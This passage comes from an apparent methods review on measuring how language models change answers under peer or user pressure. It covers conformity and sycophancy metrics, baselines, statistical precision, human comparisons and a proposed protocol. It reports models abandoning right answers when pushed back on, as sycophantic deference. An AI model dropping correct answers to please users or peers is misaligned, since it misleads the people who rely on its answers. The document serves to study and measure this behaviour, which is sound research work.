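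Both of these scores depend on how many questions the model gets right alone. Suppose a second model gets 90 questions right alone and changes the same proportions of its right and wrong answers as the first in response to its peers. Its harmful revision and conformity rates are still 40% and 30%, but its flip rate is 42% and the rise is 33 points.

Scores with similar names can count different things. In the first example, Weng and colleagues' "conformity rate" would be 40%, while Zhu and colleagues' "conformity level" would be 46% if calculated over all 100 questions. Papers should therefore print the formula, as *LLMs Trust Their Own* does. That paper also specifies that a switch to a third answer counts in the denominator but not the numerator, and that unreadable replies count in neither.

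None of these scores shows whether the model would accept a correction. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) defines correction selectivity as the beneficial revision rate under right suggestions minus the harmful revision rate under wrong ones. A model that accepts every suggestion (1 − 1) and a model that ignores every suggestion (0 − 0) both score 0, so the paper also reports the two rates separately.

The rate at which a model abandons right answers isn't directly comparable to the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models gave up about 42% of their right answers when a user pushed back, but reached the right answer in only 12.5% and 14.0% of the cases where they started out wrong. The paper points out that a model that starts out right has several wrong answers to switch to, while a model that starts out wrong has only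 one right answer to find. On a four-option question, a model that abandoned 42% of its wrong answers and picked at random among the other three options would be right 14% of the time. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any preference for wrong answers.

### Right answers that were luck

Most studies ask each question once without peers and keep it if the answer is right. A question that the model gets right half the time passes this filter half the time. If the experimenter then asks it again without peers, the model gets it wrong half the time, and each wrong answer counts as a harmful revision even though no peer caused it.

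Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 50 right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. On average, 60 questions pass the filter, 10 of them by chance. In a second round without peers, the model gets 5 of those 60 wrong, a harmful revision rate of 8.3%, and 5 of the other 40 right, a beneficial revision rate of 12.5%. Its accuracy stays at 60%. If the model's chance of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the questions, a third of the answers that passed would be wrong in the second round.

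Greedy decoding hides this problem without solving it, since an answer with a probability of 51% looks stable. It can also hide real influence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) therefore draws 20 answers to each question in every condition.

Repeated sampling makes the filter much stricter. If the model has to answer a question correctly ten times out of ten, a question it gets right half the time passes about once in a thousand attempts, but one it gets right 90% of the time still passes 35% of the time. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested how eleven frontier models react when a user objects to their answer, and drew 21 answers to each of 240 moral questions. Even when all 21 agreed, the model might still give the other answer up to 13% of the time.

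The experimenter therefore also needs a baseline without peers. It has to come from new answers, because some of the answers used to select the questions were right by luck. A question that the model gets right half the time will then be wrong about half the time in the baseline too, so the difference will be close to zero if the peers have no effect. When the peers appear in a new conversation, the baseline is the same prompt without them. When the first answer stays in view, the baseline is to ask the question again. Huang and Zhang use a stricter version, which replays the whole conversation and deletes only the user's objection.

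Their results show that a model returning to its usual answer can easily look like deference. When the conversation contained an answer that the model rarely gave, an objection made nine of ten models 32.5 to 76.8 points more likely to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the objection said. Some baseline rates of answer change are also high. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers to some arithmetic problems without any objection.

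### How precise the scores are

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These methods are more important for peer-influence benchmarks than for most others, because the main results of peer-influence benchmarks are differences between conditions.

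*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question. Suppose a model gives up 160 of 400 right answers in the named-peer condition and 120 in the no-source condition. The difference is 10 points, and if the two conditions were separate samples, the 95% margin of error would be 6.6 points. If the model gives up 110 of the answers in both conditions, 50 only with named peers and 10 only without a source, the paired comparison reduces the margin to 3.7 points without extra data.

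Pairing is harder when comparing two models, because each answers a different set of questions correctly. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the reply format out of the user's objection and into the original question. A small Qwen model then gave in to the objection more often, with a rise of 14.3 points across all 42 questions it had answered correctly and 19.0 points across the 36 that a second model had also answered correctly. Comparing models only on shared questions is fairer, but the result covers fewer and usually easier questions.

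Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent, so pooling them exaggerates the precision. If each of *m* answers to a question has a correlation of *ρ* with the others, the number of answers is worth only

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, where *N* is the total. With 400 questions, 12 prompts for each and a correlation of 0.5, the 4,800 answers are worth about 740. A simple remedy is to resample whole questions, with all their answers, when calculating the interval. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The same correlation limits the value of repeats. If difficulty is spread evenly, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of a model's average score by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds.

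Models resemble each other too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models that graded the same items had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the same formula their verdicts were equivalent to only 2.2 independent verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) accounts for this by grouping its 25 models by the company that made them, since models from one company share training data and methods.

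A researcher describing six particular models can treat them as fixed and consider only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, but a claim about language models in general rests on a sample of six models at most. Hu and Qu found that models abandoned right answers 12.9 percentage points more often when a text was attributed to an expert than when the same text had no source. If their 6,860 cases per condition were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.5 points. They warn against this assumption and also average over the 42 combinations of model and question set, which gives a difference of 16.1 points with an interval from 8.7 to 23.5. Even this interval may be too narrow, since the 42 combinations involve only six models.

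Experts had the larger effect in all six models. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 64 (0.016), but three of the six are Qwen models. If each of the four families counted only once, the lowest possible probability would be 1 in 16. Larger panels have a similar problem. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time when they compare 11 to 20 models. A single unusual model can also change the result. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the effect of sharing a model family with the majority, compared with unlabelled peers, had a *p*-value of 0.086. Leaving out Llama 3.2 3B, by far the most conformist of the 12 models, lowered it to 0.002.

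If a study uses only one prompt wording, adding questions makes its estimate more precise for that wording but doesn't remove errors that come from the wording itself. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when researchers ignored variation from the prompt wording and from the model that graded the answers.

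A study with many conditions will also find some effects by chance. The Holm method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the *p*-values for an in-group majority against unlabelled peers were 0.0075 for AI assistants, 0.036 for colours and 0.086 for model families. Correcting the three together raises the first to 0.023 and the second to 0.072, so only the result for AI assistants stays below 0.05. The much larger gap between in-group and out-group majorities doesn't depend on these tests.

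A correction for multiple tests works only if the researchers choose the tests before they see the data. Huang and Zhang chose their nine main tests after a first analysis, and they acknowledge that the correction doesn't cover that choice. They therefore repeated the central test on 80 new questions, and the result held. A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. To support a claim of no effect, Gupta and colleagues either decided in advance how small an effect would count as negligible and tested whether the effect was within that limit, or calculated how strongly the data favoured no effect.

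### Comparing models with people

*LLMs Trust Their Own* compares its models with the 32% conformity rate that Asch reported in 1951. The models that solved at least 70% of the questions alone conformed 10.4% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, and neither can simply be adjusted to match the other, because the tasks differed in difficulty. People judging Asch's lines alone almost never made a mistake, whereas these models often got their exam questions and logic puzzles wrong. Lucky guesses should raise a model's conformity rate, and people might well have conformed more than 32% of the time on questions this hard.

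The social setting differs as well. Deutsch and Gerard's anonymous subjects are a closer match for a chatbot than Asch's, and they went along with the group on 25% of trials, or on 6% to 16% if they had written down their own answer first. A model with a rate of 20% would look less conformist than the subjects who wrote nothing down and more conformist than those who did.

A thousand answers from one model are repeated measurements of a single subject, whereas Asch tested 123 people. A fair comparison would give a sample of people and several models the same questions, with and without the same peer answers, and measure how much each one's answers changed. Even then, the people would have to believe the peers were real, and nobody knows what a model assumes about its peers.

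### A complete protocol

The following design puts these points together with the controls and prompt variations described earlier.

1. Write or collect about 800 factual questions of varying difficulty, so that the models get a few hundred right and a few hundred wrong. Include some that a model can work out and some that it can only recall, add opinion questions as a separate set, and keep part of the collection unpublished.
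2. Ask each question alone 24 times, twice in each of 12 prompt wordings and always in a new conversation. Use the first 12 answers to sort the questions. For example, a question could count as reliably right if at least 11 are correct. Use the other 12 answers only as the baseline.
3. Show the peers in a new conversation under five conditions. They all give a tempting wrong answer, all give an implausible wrong answer, all give the right answer, or split evenly. In the fifth condition they give the tempting wrong answer again, but the prompt states how accurate they are and that they answered independently, which allows a comparison with the Bayesian standard.
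4. Add four controls: the tempting wrong answer without a source, the right answer without a source, neutral filler, and a user who states the tempting wrong answer as their own belief. On a quarter of the questions, repeat the main conditions with the first answer in view and a plain re-ask.
5. Draw the 12 wordings for each question from a larger pool that varies the introduction, the layout of the answers and the order of the options. Use the same 12 in every condition, so that wording can't explain a difference between conditions.
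6. On the reliably right questions, calculate the conformity and harmful revision rates for each condition and subtract the baseline. On the reliably wrong ones, do the same for the beneficial revision rate. Then calculate the source increment, and report the questions in between separately instead of discarding them.
7. Publish the formulas, the number of questions behind every rate, refusals, results for each model and wording, and intervals from resampling whole questions. Name the few main comparisons before collecting data, and correct for their number.

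This comes to 132 short answers per question, or about 106,000 per model, not counting the repeats with the first answer in view. Huang and Zhang collected about 69,000 per model, so the cost is realistic. If money is short, cutting conditions is better than cutting questions or wordings. The even split and the implausible answer could be dropped first, but the main score would be hard to interpret without the baseline or the no-source condition.

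### Whether the protocol measures peer influence

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues use the term *construct validity* for how well a benchmark's score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure, and they found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of it. Their first recommendation is to define the phenomenon. For a peer-influence test, a workable definition is the change in a model's answer caused by learning what others answered. This definition excludes the effect of an unattributed claim, and a test in which the peers are always unanimous and wrong covers only part of the phenomenon.

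The protocol should first give the same result when repeated. Gupta and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with new samples, and all three main differences were within a point of the originals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The earlier method it adapts also used positive controls, where the right result is known in advance. For a peer-influence test, a researcher could take the answers a model gives on its own, replace a random 10% with the answer the peers would push, and check that the score measures the change correctly.

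A similar check is whether the scores differ between models that ought to differ. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) set up one chatbot to be more sycophantic and another to be less so, and confirmed that people's ratings on the scale differed between the two. A valid scale must pass this check, but passing is fairly easy, because a model instructed to agree may be much more obviously sycophantic than one that gives way without being told to.

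Tests meant to capture the same tendency should rank models similarly. *PARROT* (2025) reports that the tests in Syco-bench, a sycophancy benchmark, had correlations below 0.3 with each other. A low correlation could mean that the tests measure different things or that each is noisy. Two tests that measure exactly the same thing will correlate at only about 0.6 if each correlates at 0.6 with a repeat of itself.

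Huang and Zhang separated these explanations. Some of their users stated the opposite view and others only disputed the model's answer, with three strengths of each. The rankings of ten models had an average correlation of 0.82 among the three opinions and 0.88 among the three disputes, so noise doesn't explain the correlation of −0.01 between opinions and disputes. GPT-5 mini moved the most when a user confidently stated the opposite view (38.1 points) but only 4.7 points after a mild dispute. Peers who name another answer and peers who only say "I disagree" may therefore need separate scores.

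A high correlation between two tests can also mislead. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that standard methods for extracting abilities from benchmark results often measure model size instead. Two peer-influence tests could similarly agree because weaker models make more lucky guesses and score higher on both. Researchers should check whether the agreement remains among models of similar accuracy, which takes many models. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 is about −0.2 to 0.9 with ten models, and still about 0.2 to 0.7 with thirty.

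The score should also measure something other than general instability and sycophancy. Instability is easier to check, because the neutral filler shows how often each model changes its answer without peer pressure. If that rate predicts the peer score almost perfectly, the peer score adds little information. To check for sycophancy, the researcher can measure the influence of peers and of the user in two formats, such as multiple choice and free text. Suppose, for example, that the peer scores from the two formats correlate at 0.5 across models, while the peer and user scores within multiple choice correlate at 0.8. The format, or a general readiness to give way, would then explain more of the score than who is speaking. The peers and the user must also name the same answer, because Gupta and colleagues found that naming an answer raised the rate at which models adopted it by 14.1 to 49.5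 points.

The last check is whether the score predicts what happens in real groups. *LLMs Trust Their Own* leaves this question open for its own results. Researchers could have five copies of each model discuss new questions, then record how many right answers they lose and how many wrong ones they correct. The peer-influence score should predict these numbers better than the members' starting answers alone do. This comparison is needed because a group that starts with four wrong members out of five will often end up wrong however independent they are. Mixed groups would be a harder test, since a score from scripted peers without labels doesn't measure how models treat peers from other model families.

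A score that predicts behaviour in one kind of group may not predict it in others, so Reid and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several kinds of assessment. If a score is repeatable and distinct from sycophancy but doesn't predict group behaviour, the scripted prompts may be unlike the messages in live group discussions. Researchers could test this by replaying messages from the live discussions to a single model and checking whether the prediction improves.
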